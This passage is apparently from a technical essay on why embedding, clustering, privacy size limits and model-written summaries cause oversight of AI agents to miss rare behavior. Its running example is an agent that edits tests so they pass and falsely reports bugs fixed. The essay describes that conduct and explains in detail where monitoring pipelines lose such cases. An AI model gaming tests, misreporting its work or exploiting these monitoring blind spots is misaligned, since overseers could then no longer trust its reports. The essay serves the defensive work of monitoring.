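The method has limits that matter for rare behavior. The software that Jiang and colleagues used accepts only 2,048 tokens, which is less than the average action in the *Hodoscope* dataset with the long actions. Analysts could split a long transcript and take each feature's maximum over the parts, but so many features might then be active that transcripts would look alike again. The method also costs more than ordinary embeddings, and it can represent only the concepts that the autoencoder learned from its training data,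 in this case chat conversations. About 4,000 of the 65,536 features had no label. The researchers think this may be because the developer, Goodfire, removed many harmful features. Those may be the features that a safety analyst needs.

### Flattening to two dimensions

Analysts often view embeddings on a flat map. Clio has one, and *Hodoscope* draws its own with a common method called t-SNE. For each point, t-SNE converts the distances to all other points into probabilities of being neighbors, which add up to 1. It then arranges the points on the plane so that the distances there give similar probabilities. Because the probabilities must add up to 1 even for a very isolated point, t-SNE assigns that point neighbors and draws it close to them.

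Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) show in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that t-SNE can't separate an outlier from the other points by more than about 3.3 times their total width, however remote the outlier is in the original data. In practice the gap was seldom more than a fifth of that width. They also used t-SNE to map 5,050 financial records, of which 50 were fraudulent. t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the rest, while principal component analysis, an older method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most, left them mostly separate. Preliminary experiments suggest that UMAP, a popular alternative to t-SNE, has some of the same faults. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations* (2025) proves that for many datasets, no map with a fixed, small number of dimensions can keep all neighbors close and all others apart, so a better algorithm can't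 solve the problem completely.

A small, tight group of outputs is more likely to stay visible on a t-SNE map than an isolated point. Earlier mathematical work shows that t-SNE keeps well-separated clusters apart. In one *Hodoscope* dataset, 79 of 4,006 actions (2%) used "git log", and they formed a cluster that a reviewer could spot within minutes. But Zhong and colleagues warn that a behavior found in very few transcripts may not form a visible cluster. Analysts looking for outliers should therefore measure distances in the original embeddings and use the map only for browsing.

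### Choosing facets and checking them

An analyst can prevent some of these losses by extracting several facets from each output. For the bug-fixing agent, the questions could be:

1. What task did the user request?
2. What did the agent change, including anything outside the request?
3. Does the agent's final report match what it did?
4. Did the agent do anything unexpected, and at which step?

A model can answer all four questions in one reading, so the extra questions take little more compute. The company should embed each answer separately, because a joint embedding would again mix conduct with topic. The question about anything unexpected is the only one that doesn't require the analyst to guess where the problem lies. But it depends on what the summarizing model flags as unexpected, and the "git log" example shows that a capable model can treat an exploit as routine. Asking for the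 step at least lets a person check the answer.

Before processing all 100,000 transcripts, the company can test whether its summaries give similar behaviors similar embeddings. Zhong and colleagues did this with 19 ordinary agent actions, including file searches, code edits and test runs, some of which were the same kind of action in different projects. They summarized and embedded all 19, compared every pair, and revised the prompt until similarity was high for actions of the same kind and low for the rest.

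The company could write a few examples of edited tests in unrelated apps, along with honest repairs in the same apps. Suppose the edited test in the payment form has a similarity of 0.70 with the edited test in the weather app, but 0.85 with an honest repair of the payment form. The summaries then still encode mainly the topic, and the company should change the question or the wording before clustering.

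## How clustering absorbs small groups and size limits delete them

Suppose the company has rewritten its summaries to describe conduct in general terms, so that the 20 edited tests now form a tight group near a large cluster of honest changes to tests. Analysts can still miss the group because Clio's clustering algorithm, k-means, minimizes the total squared distance between points and their cluster centers, and giving 20 outputs their own cluster would reduce that total only slightly.

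### Why k-means gives small groups low priority

The total that k-means tries to reduce is:

total = sum over all outputs of (distance to the nearest center)²

If the analyst allows one more center, the best place for it is wherever it lowers this total most. Take a cluster of N outputs and a small group of m outputs, bunched together at distance d from the cluster's center. The extra center can do one of two things:

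1. It can serve the small group. Each of the m outputs was adding about d² to the total and now adds almost nothing, so the saving is about m·d².
2. It can help split the large cluster in half. If the outputs follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ along the cluster's widest axis, the middle of each half lies about 0.8σ from the old center. Moving the centers there saves 0.8² or about 0.64σ² per output, which comes to 0.64·N·σ².

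The small group therefore wins the center only if m·d² is larger than 0.64·N·σ², or:

d > σ·√(0.64·N/m)

| Size of the small group | Distance needed next to a cluster of 1,000 | Distance needed next to a cluster of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.6σ | 1.8σ |
| 5 | 11σ | 3.6σ |
| 1 | 25σ | 8σ |

If the company's 20 edited tests lie 4σ from the center of 1,000 honest changes, giving them their own cluster center would reduce the total squared distance to the centers by 320σ². Using that center to split the honest changes would reduce it by 640σ², so k-means would produce two similar clusters of honest changes and leave the edited tests in one of them.

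The derivation assumes that the large cluster is bell-shaped, that m is much smaller than N, and that the small group competes with only one large cluster for a center. In a real collection it competes with every cluster, including wide ones on unrelated topics, which makes it harder for the group to get its own center. But 5.6σ is a smaller distance than it sounds, because σ measures the spread along a single axis and embeddings have hundreds. In a cluster that is equally wide along 100 axes, a typical output lies 10σ from the center, so a tight group could be closer to the center than a typical output and still get its own center.

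The standard algorithm can also miss the best placement, since it only adjusts the centers it starts with. If it starts from 1,000 outputs picked at random from the 100,000, the chance that they include any of the 20 edited tests is only 18%. Some versions pick starting points that are far apart, which helps a group far from the others more than a group close to a large one.

In experiments for *K-means clustering versus validation measures*, Xiong, Wu and Chen (2006) also found that k-means tends to produce clusters of relatively uniform size. The standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their mean was usually between about 0.3 and 1.0. In a long-tailed collection with ten kinds of 9,000 outputs each and 500 kinds of 20 each, the same ratio is about 6. Wu, Chen and colleagues, in *External validation measures for K-means clustering*, use the term "uniform effect" for k-means's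 tendency toward uniform sizes on highly imbalanced data.

Xiong and colleagues also found that entropy, a common score for comparing clusters with known categories, gives better scores to algorithms that even out cluster sizes. An analyst who relies on that score could therefore choose an algorithm that absorbs small groups. *A data distribution view of clustering algorithms* reports that another method, UPGMA, tends to make cluster sizes less even. It starts with every output alone and repeatedly merges the two groups whose members are closest on average, so a remote group can stay separate until late. But it needs the distance between every pair of outputs, which is about five billion distances for 100,000 transcripts.

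Tamkin and colleagues don't publish the values of k they used in Clio, because someone could use them to work out how much coordinated activity could occur without forming a distinct cluster. In their manual review, on average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. That is a good result for a survey of common uses, but 20 edited tests in a cluster of about 1,000 would be only 2%, and a reviewer could mistake them for ordinary clustering errors.

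### What more clusters cost

A larger k makes the clusters smaller, so k-means can separate a small group at a shorter distance. Tamkin and colleagues base their cost estimate on 100,000 conversations in 1,000 clusters, an average of 100 each. The group of edited tests would need to be only 1.8σ away from a cluster of that size, so k-means might well separate it. A larger k still does not help with scattered cases.

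However, most of the additional centers go to common topics, so the analyst has to read duplicate titles. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that differences in how Claude words its summaries can split one topic across several clusters, and that a single cluster can combine several smaller behaviors. Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters. If the company raised k to 5,000, clusters would average 20 transcripts each, and reading the 5,000 titles would take about 14 hours at ten seconds per title. Many of those titles would describe honest changes to tests in slightly different words.

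Sorting answers into too few clusters can give a false impression of the whole collection. The 2025 paper *Artificial Hivemind* asked 25 models for a metaphor involving time and reported that the answers formed two primary clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 15 newer models and used another model to record what each of the 750 answers compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers. Weavers appeared in 13.6%, less often than sculptors or pickpockets. Another 23 comparisons appeared in fewer than seven answers each. Many of these rare comparisons came from answers that listed several metaphors, and far fewer remained when the researchers counted only answers that gave one.

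Schaeffer and colleagues also ran three clustering methods on 2,150 answers from the original researchers. One found four clusters, another five, and the third more than 40. The number of clusters depends heavily on the method, so an analyst can't treat it as a count of the kinds of output in the data.

### Density-based clustering and the noise bin

Some algorithms can leave an output unclustered. The most common is HDBSCAN, the default in BERTopic, an open-source program that finds topics in text. *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions using BERTopic* (2025) clustered chatbot conversations with HDBSCAN rather than k-means, which often forced conversations into clusters that fit them badly.

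HDBSCAN looks for regions where outputs lie close together. *Are Economists Open to AI?* (2026) explains the procedure in three steps:

1. For each output, HDBSCAN measures the distance to its s-th nearest neighbor, where the analyst sets s. This "core distance" is short in a dense region and long in a sparse one.
2. It redefines the distance between two outputs as the largest of three numbers: their actual distance and their two core distances. An isolated output is now far from everything, even from its nearest neighbor.
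3. It links the outputs into a tree using the shortest of these distances, examines how the tree breaks up at every level of density, and keeps the groups that hold together over a wide range of levels.

This suits the edited tests better than k-means does. They don't have to be 5.6σ from the center of a larger cluster if they are dense and a sparser gap separates them from their neighbors. But they also have to reach the minimum cluster size, the smallest number of outputs that HDBSCAN accepts as a cluster. The 20 can form a cluster if the minimum is 15, but not if it is 25, however distinctive they are. In BERTopic, this setting is named the minimum topic size, as a copy of its code on Hugging Face shows.

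Raising the minimum cluster size can also raise s, which analysts may not expect. According to the guide to the hdbscan software, s takes the same value as the minimum unless the analyst sets it separately. A larger s lengthens the core distances, so more outputs look isolated. In the guide's example, which clusters images of handwritten digits, a minimum of 60 produced just two clusters and left most images outside both. Returning s to 15 while keeping the minimum at 60 restored most of the earlier clusters, apart from some of the smaller ones.

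HDBSCAN labels outputs that fall outside every cluster as "noise", regardless of their quality, and BERTopic collects them under topic −1. *Clustering without clusters* (2026), which applies HDBSCAN to recordings of brain activity, warns that a "noise" segment is not necessarily a noisy recording. In model outputs, "noise" can include one-off events, groups below the minimum size, and ordinary outputs that lie between two clusters.

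The bin is often very large. *Experiments on Generalizability of BERTopic on Multi-Domain Short Text* (de Groot, Aliannejadi and Haas, 2022) found that it held about 74% of students' comments on their university courses. A forum post titled *I am running Bert topic with default options* reports that it held 13,573 of 40,000 single-sentence texts, about a third. It held only 10.7% of the metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues reanalyzed. These differences partly reflect the settings, so the size of the bin is a poor measure of how much rare behavior a collection contains.

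According to BERTopic's documentation, as quoted in the same forum post, topic −1 "should typically be ignored". Ignoring it is sensible when listing common topics, but an analyst looking for rare behavior would be discarding the part of the data where one-off events are most likely to be.

Reading the bin is also difficult. If it holds half of the company's transcripts and all 20 edited tests, the tests make up 0.04% of the bin, compared with 0.02% of the whole collection, so the analyst still needs a way to narrow it down. *Pattern Intelligence* (2026), which looks for patterns in rejected and underpaid medical bills, runs HDBSCAN a second time on the noise alone and finds structure that the first run missed. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) keeps the noise as a sign of atypical cases, on which human and model judgments are most likely to differ.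 How well HDBSCAN finds rare behavior when the bin is used this way is a separate question from how well it describes topics.

For the student comments, de Groot and colleagues recommend k-means, which has no outlier bin, because every response matters. K-means assigns every comment to a topic, but it counts an unusual comment as another example of a common topic and doesn't mark it as a poor fit. Its topics were also less coherent than HDBSCAN's in the student data. On a scale from −1 to 1, where a higher score means that a topic's words are more strongly related, k-means scored 0.032 across all faculties and HDBSCAN scored 0.091.

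Lowering the minimum cluster size keeps more small groups, but it also creates false ones. scikit-learn's *Demo of HDBSCAN clustering algorithm* clusters 750 artificial points drawn from four groups. A minimum of 5 or 25 gives the correct four clusters, but a minimum of 3 gives 91, because HDBSCAN then treats many small chance groupings of points as clusters. The same problem occurs with real text at higher minimums. *Does Documentation Matter?* (2024), which clustered sentences from software documentation, found that a minimum of about 20 produced many topics with very few sentences in each.

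### Size limits that protect privacy

A small group that does form a cluster may still not reach the analyst. Clio's size limits for research set minimums for both conversations and accounts, and a cluster has to meet both. If the 20 edited tests came from three customers, the account minimum could remove them even though 20 transcripts were enough.

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights, and *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a 2026 pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organization METR each studied about 250,000 conversations. The outside researchers saw only the clusters and their sizes. Size limits still applied, and according to the appendix, Anthropic merges some clusters that are too small to release individually. The edited tests could therefore be merged with, say, renamed test files, under a description that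 has to fit both. Anthropic also acknowledges that errors are hard to catch because no one can read the underlying conversations.

Subtraction can sometimes reveal a case that the size limits were supposed to hide. In an example from the appendix, Anthropic reports that in a cluster of 100 conversations, 70% showed low frustration and 29% medium, so the remaining conversation must have been the only one with high frustration. An analyst could learn that a rare case exists, but not what happened in it.

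Size limits are meant to protect users. Anthropic's examples of harm include revealing that a named person discussed their bankruptcy with Claude, or revealing something sensitive about the members of one local congregation. In Clio's original privacy tests, about 10% of raw conversations contained private information, compared with about 1.5% of their summaries. The final cluster descriptions contained almost none, though size limits were only one of several protections. In 2026, privacy specialists at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the pilot data and failed, but they did link one cluster to a popular open-source project through its distinctive wording. In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster, which will also remove more small clusters.

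How small a cluster can safely be depends on its subject. Anthropic notes that narrowing a cluster to twenty people who like swimming is much less serious than narrowing one to twenty people who want advice on ending a relationship. A fixed minimum applies to both equally. A cluster labeled "Changed a test's expected value and reported the bug as fixed" describes the agent's behavior and reveals nothing about the user, but the software would delete it at the same size as a cluster about a rare illness.

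### Differential privacy

Clio's protections depend partly on a model following instructions to omit private details, so nobody can prove how much they protect. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a Google system with a mathematical privacy guarantee. *SHIP* (2026), a later paper on private text analysis, describes Urania as a differentially private version of Clio. Google has used Urania on real conversations, including in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), a study of what people ask its Nano Banana image model to do.

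Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the result. Let M be the system, let D and D′ be two collections that differ by one conversation, and let S be any set of possible reports. The system is (ε, δ)-differentially private if:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger privacy. As *CLIOPATRA* (2026) explains, someone who sees the report can't reliably tell whether it was based on D or D′. By design, this prevents the system from discovering one-off events. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, a report of a given event is at most 2.7 times as likely with the relevant transcript in the data as without it. The system would almost never report the event without the transcript, so it will almost never report it with the transcript either.

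For a group of 20 the guarantee is much weaker, because the limit of e^ε applies again for each additional transcript. The definition would allow a system to report the edited tests. Whether Urania would do so depends on its procedure:

1. A private version of k-means computes the cluster centers, and Urania assigns each conversation to the nearest one.
2. Urania adds random noise to each cluster's size and skips the cluster if the result is below a threshold.
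3. A model picks up to five keywords for each conversation in a sample from the cluster. The keywords come from a fixed list, which in the main tests has about 200 entries.
4. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes the summary from only the most frequent keywords.

With the setting that Liu and colleagues used, the noise in step 2 usually changes the size by only one or two, so the threshold matters more to a group of 20. The keyword list could be a greater obstacle, since a word must be common across the whole collection to get onto it. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the overall loss to step 1. With stronger privacy, the algorithm produces fewer usable centers, and some are so far from the data that no conversation belongs to them.

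They tested Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations, comparing its summaries with those of a simplified Clio that has no formal privacy guarantee:

| Privacy | ε for clustering | Topic coverage | How often a judge model preferred Urania's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no limit | 0.907 | not reported |
| Very low | 10 | 0.723 | 62% |
| Low | 8 | 0.461 | 65% |
| Medium | 4 | 0.271 | 69% |
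| High | 2 | 0.078 | 64% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at very low privacy to 300 at high privacy. Between very low and low privacy, the number of clusters fell by only 11%, but topic coverage fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the private clustering systematically excludes certain kinds of conversation, though they could not tell which kinds from their evaluation. The judge model's preferences don't reflect this loss because the model compared summaries of the same conversation one pair at a time, and a summary can be clear and well written even if most of the other topics are missing from the report.

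### Restricting access instead

Anthropic's safety investigators work without Clio's size limits or the automated check that removes identifying cluster descriptions, and they can trace results to individual accounts. To compensate, Anthropic lets only a small number of authorized staff see these results, according to its *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*

This seems the right choice for finding rare harm, because it protects users without deleting the evidence. But outside researchers and the public see data without the small clusters, so they can't use it to check whether a rare behavior occurs. The company in the example is investigating its own agent and could restrict access in the same way. Switching off the size limits would not recover edited tests that k-means had already absorbed into a larger cluster.

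### Small clusters under broad headings

Analysts may overlook a small cluster even if it survives, because they usually start at the top of a hierarchy. In Clio's cost estimate, 1,000 clusters are grouped under 100 middle-level headings, which are grouped under ten top-level headings. An average top-level heading covers 10,000 conversations, so a cluster of 20 would make up 0.2% of it.

Clio builds each level by having a model propose broader categories, assign every cluster to one of them, and then rename each category to reflect everything it contains. A category with more varied contents needs a vaguer name. In one example from Tamkin and colleagues, a user asks about ranked matches in the online game Roblox. The lowest-level cluster is "Advise on competitive gaming strategies and rankings", but the top-level heading is "Create and analyze diverse media content and entertainment". Two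 other examples, a philosophical question about what is real and a request to reduce the computing power needed to train a model, both fall under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields".

Human reviewers judged 97% of the higher-level titles accurate, and "debug and test software" would be accurate even for a category containing the edited tests. Clio's instructions slightly favor names that clearly describe harmful behavior, which might help if the small cluster already had such a name.

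Combining clusters can also lead researchers to discard some of them. In *Modeling Discourse Profiles in Climate Misinformation Discourse*, Gao, Shan and colleagues (2026) used k-means to sort TikTok comments about climate change into 21 clusters. They then had GPT-5 group the clusters into six broader profiles and a leftover category named "Noise / Low-Signal", which they excluded from the analysis. The leftover category included emoji spam, but also a cluster named "Shared Anxiety", which could well interest someone studying how people talk about climate change.

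An analyst can avoid the hierarchy by listing the lowest-level clusters and sorting them by something other than size. Clio's interface can sort clusters by other facets, so the company could add a yes-or-no facet for whether the agent's final report matched what it did. If the model answered correctly for all 20 transcripts in the cluster of edited tests, the cluster would have a mismatch rate of 100% and appear at the top of the list. If every other report were accurate, the rate would be 2% for a middle-level heading with 1,000 transcripts and 0.2% for a top-level heading with 10,000.

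## Why model-written summaries report what is common

The titles, descriptions and overview that a model writes for analysts can omit the edited tests even when a cluster contains them. The model may never read a transcript with an edited test, it may be instructed to report only common patterns, or it may read about the edit but not treat it as important enough to mention. The company needs to know which of these is happening, because unread transcripts call for a larger sample, while bad instructions have to be rewritten.

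### Transcripts that the model never reads

Suppose that five transcripts in a cluster of 1,000 contain an edited test, and the model that names the cluster reads a random sample of 30. The chance that all five are among the 970 it doesn't read is:

970/1000 × 969/999 × 968/998 × 967/997 × 966/996 ≈ 0.86

The model therefore sees an edited test only about 14% of the time. The same calculation for other samples from a cluster of 1,000 gives these chances of seeing at least one case:

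| Transcripts read | 1 case in the cluster | 5 cases | 20 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 30 | 3% | 14% | 46% |
| 100 | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| 300 | 30% | 83% | 99.9% |

The model would have to read about 450 transcripts, nearly half the cluster, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the five. If the 20 cases are scattered over 20 clusters of this size, there is a 46% chance that at least one of the 20 samples includes a case. If one does, the model would probably see one odd transcript among 29 ordinary ones.

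Developers who judge clustering by the usual quality measures have little reason to use larger samples. *Summaries as Centroids for Interpretable and Scalable Text Clustering* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2025) describes a version of k-means in which a model periodically summarizes each cluster, and the embedding of that summary becomes the cluster's new center. The model reads every document in the cluster in one variant and only ten in another. With several rounds of summaries, the ten-document variant matched the known categories slightly better than the full variant on all five benchmarks. Ten documents are enough to show a cluster's main topic, and losing a rare case barely changes the score on a benchmark that measures main topics. Diaz-Rodriguez warns, however, that a small sample may be inadequate for clusters with mixed contents.

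He picks the ten documents by a method that favors ones far from those already picked. This can help surface a rare group if its embeddings are far from the rest. If the five edited tests are twice as far from the picked transcripts as the others are, each is four times as likely to be picked next, and the chance of seeing at least one among 30 picks rises from 14% to about 44%. If their embeddings look ordinary, the method doesn't raise that chance.

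A transcript can also have little effect on the summary even when it is in the prompt. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarize European Parliament debates and found that the models systematically left out speeches from the middle. Telling the models to "give equal attention to all speakers" did not help. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) reviews earlier experiments that found a similar pattern in question answering, where models did best when the relevant text was near the beginning or end of the prompt.

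Model-written summaries can resemble the beginning of their source only slightly more than the middle. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), the average similarity was 0.83–0.86 for the beginning and 0.82–0.84 for the middle. This difference matters little for a theme that recurs throughout the prompt, but it could determine whether the summary includes a detail that occurs only once.

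### Instructions that ask for what is common

Docent, a tool from Transluce, uses an AI agent to investigate a collection of agent runs and write a report. An example prompt in its documentation asks for "actionable, prevalent failure modes" and defines prevalent ones as "common in the dataset". That suits a developer deciding what to fix next, but edited tests are far too rare to qualify, so a model that left them out would be following the instruction.

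Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a stricter filter in *Introspection Adapters*. They train an add-on that makes a model describe behaviors it learned in fine-tuning, collect many of these descriptions, and have Claude Sonnet 4.5 condense them in batches of ten. For each batch, they tell Claude to group similar descriptions, give a count and one or two examples per group, and include at most two ungrouped descriptions that seem specific. Their second prompt, which combines the batches, includes an instruction to identify what looks like noise and lists low counts and appearance in only one batch as signs of it.

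Shenoy and colleagues look for a consensus because many individual descriptions are false. In one test, they used models that had learned to comply with harmful requests written in code. The models described this behavior in 7–28% of their answers, but the five final guesses included it 57.8% of the time. Common descriptions can also be false. In the only set of guesses the paper prints for this test, the top guess is a false description that the add-on often produces, and the correct guess comes second.

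On the company's transcripts, summaries written with these prompts would probably omit the edited tests. If the software puts 100,000 transcripts into random batches of ten, the 20 cases have a 98% chance of landing in 20 different batches, so each looks like a one-off. The cap drops some of them when a batch contains more than two oddities, and the second prompt treats the rest as likely noise. Only a model that compared thousands of batches at once could detect the pattern. Putting similar transcripts in the same batch would avoid this, if their embeddings represent conduct rather than the type of app.

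### What models consider worth mentioning

Diaz-Rodriguez illustrates what he calls "minority-topic overshadowing" with a cluster of user messages. One user asks how to book a train ticket for tomorrow, another asks whether a single payment can cover a round trip, and a third wants to cancel a ticket and get a refund. The model summarizes the cluster as "Questions about booking train tickets." This summary omits the refund request, even though it is one of only three messages shown, a far larger share than any rare behavior would have.

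He thinks any method that represents a cluster by a single summary or average has this limitation. In his method, the omission also affects the next round of clustering, because the new center is the embedding of a summary about booking.

A summary can omit a serious problem even when every message in the cluster is about it. In another of his examples, three customers ask their bank to freeze, block or replace a card that was lost, stolen or misused, but the summary is "Questions about using the banking service."

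Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, measured what models treat as important by having 13 of them summarize medical abstracts, sections of research papers and meeting transcripts in 200, 100, 50, 20 and 10 words. They reasoned that a model drops the least important information first as the limit tightens. Each model's priorities were almost identical from run to run (average correlation 0.98) but matched the ratings of 18 experts only weakly (average correlation 0.24). For instance, all three physicians gave a trial's statistical results the top rating of 5, while the models' summaries implied a rating of 2.5. The experts also disagreed with one another, especially in astrophysics, which explains part of the weak correlation.

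The models did not omit content just because it was rare. Only 26% of the medical abstracts reported adverse effects, but the summaries of those abstracts consistently included them. Adverse effects were still over a thousand times as common as the edited tests. More importantly, a model summarizing one abstract has no information about how many others report adverse effects. This suggests that models favor common content mainly when they condense many outputs in one prompt, and that summaries of single transcripts are the better place to catch a rare case.

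Even in a single document, models miss important content when it is thinly spread. Elaraby and Litman (2025), in *ARC*, tested eight open-weight models on 1,049 court opinions. Sentences that state the legal issue, the reasons or the conclusion make up about 8% of an opinion but 67% of an expert's summary. The best model covered about 72% of the essential content, while the experts' summaries covered 98%. In scientific articles, where argumentative sentences make up 74% of the text, the best model came closer to the human summaries, scoring 0.80 compared with 0.84.

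The summaries of court opinions mostly failed by leaving facts out. The model with the best coverage omitted 28% of the essential facts and got 3% wrong, so checking for false statements would have missed most of the problem. The tested models had at most 14 billion parameters, and coverage generally rose with size, so current models may do better. An edited test is an even smaller part of the material being summarized, at perhaps one step in 50.

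### DeliberationBank

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests what happens to unusual texts when a model summarizes hundreds at once. It presents DeliberationBank, a dataset for judging how well models summarize public consultations. The researchers collected 300 written opinions from people in the United States on each of ten questions, covering topics such as tipping, health care and tariffs. Eighteen models, from the very small Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, summarized between 10 and 300 opinions at a time.

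Another 4,500 people wrote their own opinions and rated how well a summary represented them. The researchers trained a small judge model on these ratings. It reads one opinion and one summary and scores from 0 to 1 how well the summary covers the opinion.

For a separate study of minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about the Trump administration's tariffs and one about how AI has changed people's lives. Each model summarized all 1,000 opinions together. The researchers identified minority opinions in two ways, which mostly selected different people. They asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the country, and they used embeddings and an outlier score called the local outlier factor to select unusual opinions. The table shows how much lower each group scored than everyone else:

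| Group | Tariffs | AI in daily life |
|---|---|---|
| Self-described minority | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
| Unusual by embedding | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Random group of the same size | 0.001–0.002 | 0.001–0.002 |

The researchers repeated the embedding comparison on all ten questions, using 300 opinions per question. The average gap was 0.036, compared with 0.001 for random groups, and every model's gap was between 0.031 and 0.040. For scale, the overall scores of the best and worst models differed by 0.07.

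The average score rose as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then stayed level up to 300. But the average would barely change if a summary lost a rare opinion. If a summary of 1,000 opinions dropped five of them completely, so that their scores fell from 0.6 to 0, the average would fall by only 0.003. Unlike in the parliamentary debates, the order of the opinions had no clear effect in the two models the researchers checked.

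Some of the gap may come from the judge model. It could give unusual opinions lower scores because its training data contained few like them, and the comparison with random groups can't rule this out. The gaps are nearly equal across very different models, which fits that explanation but also fits a tendency that all the models share.

When a model condenses hundreds of texts in one prompt, it covers the unusual ones less well, and a more capable model doesn't clearly fix this. The same is probably true when the texts record model behavior, but the size of the gap in the tariff study does not carry over. The opinions selected by embedding in that study made up about a tenth of the total, 500 times the prevalence of the edited tests. An unusual opinion about tariffs resembles other opinions about tariffs, so a general summary still covers part of it, whereas a summary about bug fixing covers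 nothing that matters about an edited test. People also state their opinions openly, while the agent conceals the edit.

The two kinds of summary also have different purposes. A summary of a consultation might reasonably give each view space in proportion to its support, but a report on the transcripts that did the same would give the edited tests one word in 5,000.

### How repeated merging compounds the loss

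A single prompt can't hold 100,000 summaries, so software often has a model summarize them in batches, then summarize those summaries, and so on until one report remains. If a detail survives each merge with probability s, it survives L levels with probability s^L. At s = 0.5, a detail has a 12.5% chance of surviving three levels.

The batch size determines the number of levels. With batches of 100, the company needs three levels, going from 100,000 summaries to 1,000, then 10, then 1. With batches of ten it needs five, so a detail has only a 3% chance of reaching the final summary if s = 0.5. Even if 90% of details survived each merge, five levels would lose 41% of them.

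These figures apply to a one-off event, such as the false police tip. The 20 edited tests have better odds with batches of 100, because at least one mention will very probably survive the first two levels. But the last merge combines all the remaining mentions. If the model treats them as one minor detail with a 50% chance of being kept, the overall chance that the report includes them is still just under 50%.

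The order of merging also matters. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026), which deals with condensing passages for question answering, warns that every merge risks losing information. If a model merges passages one pair at a time, an early passage may go through almost every later merge, so reducing 1,000 passages to 10 could rewrite it up to 990 times. Merging all the pairs in each round in parallel limits this to seven.

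Merging in stages can still work better than one long prompt. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the bias against mid-debate speeches by having the model summarize each speech separately before combining the summaries. Each summary had fixed fields for the issue, position, arguments and any proposals, plus a few quotations. Cunningham and colleagues note that earlier research found staged summaries helpful for scientific papers, which have a set structure, but harmful for other kinds of text. Fixed fields probably help because the model has to look for the same information in every speech, including those it would otherwise skip.

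### Prompts that keep single cases, and what they cost

For each batch of transcripts, the company could give the model these instructions:

1. Describe what most of the transcripts have in common.
2. List separately every transcript in which the agent did something the user would object to, even if it happened only once.
3. For each entry, give the transcript's number, quote the relevant step and rate its severity.
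4. Do not combine or drop entries to save space.

Ordinary code can then copy the separate list into the final report, so no later merge can remove an entry. But at two entries per batch of ten, the list would have 20,000 entries, and reading them at ten seconds each would take about 56 hours. At most 0.1% of them would be edited tests. The company could cluster the entries, which would be easier than clustering all the transcripts because most of the ordinary ones would be gone. It could also limit the list, as Shenoy and colleagues do, but it should keep the most severe entries instead of a fixed number per batch.

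Severity ratings help with that choice. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic monitors people who have Claude operate a computer. A model summarizes each interaction in a few hundred tokens, then summarizes hundreds of these summaries together, usually from one user. At either level it can also assign a harm tier, which determines what staff review. Anthropic gives the model a list of known harms and instructs it to flag other clearly harmful use as well. The model flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which were not on the list.

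Anthropic's reviewers judged 98% of the summaries of single interactions complete enough to assess harm, but the other 2% would be 2,000 of the company's transcripts, enough to include all 20 edited tests. Summaries of whole accounts are harder to check. Staff read the cited interactions and a random sample only if they agree that the account summary points to misuse, so this review is better at finding false alarms than omissions.

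A model's direct ratings of importance may also match human judgment better than its choices of what to mention in a summary. In experiments by Trienes and colleagues, GPT-4o's explicit ratings of importance correlated at 0.53 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.25 for the priorities implied by its summaries. But the explicit ratings varied more between runs, so the company might average several.

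Code should pass the ratings to each higher level of the summary, because a model that merges them may hide a severe case in an average. The simplest rule gives each cluster the highest rating of any transcript in it, but false alarms can make this useless. If the model wrongly gives the top rating to 1% of about 100,000 honest transcripts, it will produce about 1,000 false alarms, and 63% of clusters with 100 transcripts will get the top rating by mistake. Passing along the number of top-rated transcripts and their identifiers preserves more information.

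Identifiers also let an analyst check a count against its sources. The software has to pass them through every step because, according to Docent's documentation, a step can cite only items it received directly, not items that earlier steps cited. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) passes the source passages themselves to later steps, either beside the summaries or in place of them. The model may then recover a detail that a summary left out, but every prompt is longer, and someone still has to choose the passages.

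Citations show where a reported finding came from, but not what the report omits. The company could therefore require the model to assign every transcript to a finding or to a leftover list, and have code check that none is missing. This adds output for every transcript, and the model could still file a transcript containing an edited test under "debugging".

Finally, the company can shuffle the transcripts into new batches and repeat the analysis. If each run has an independent 14% chance of including one of the five cases in a cluster, ten runs have a 78% chance but require ten times as much reading. Reading 300 transcripts once gives an 83% chance for about the same amount, but shuffling also varies each transcript's position in the prompt and which others appear with it. The company should keep findings that appear in any run, because requiring agreement between runs would remove most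 of the cases that the extra runs found.

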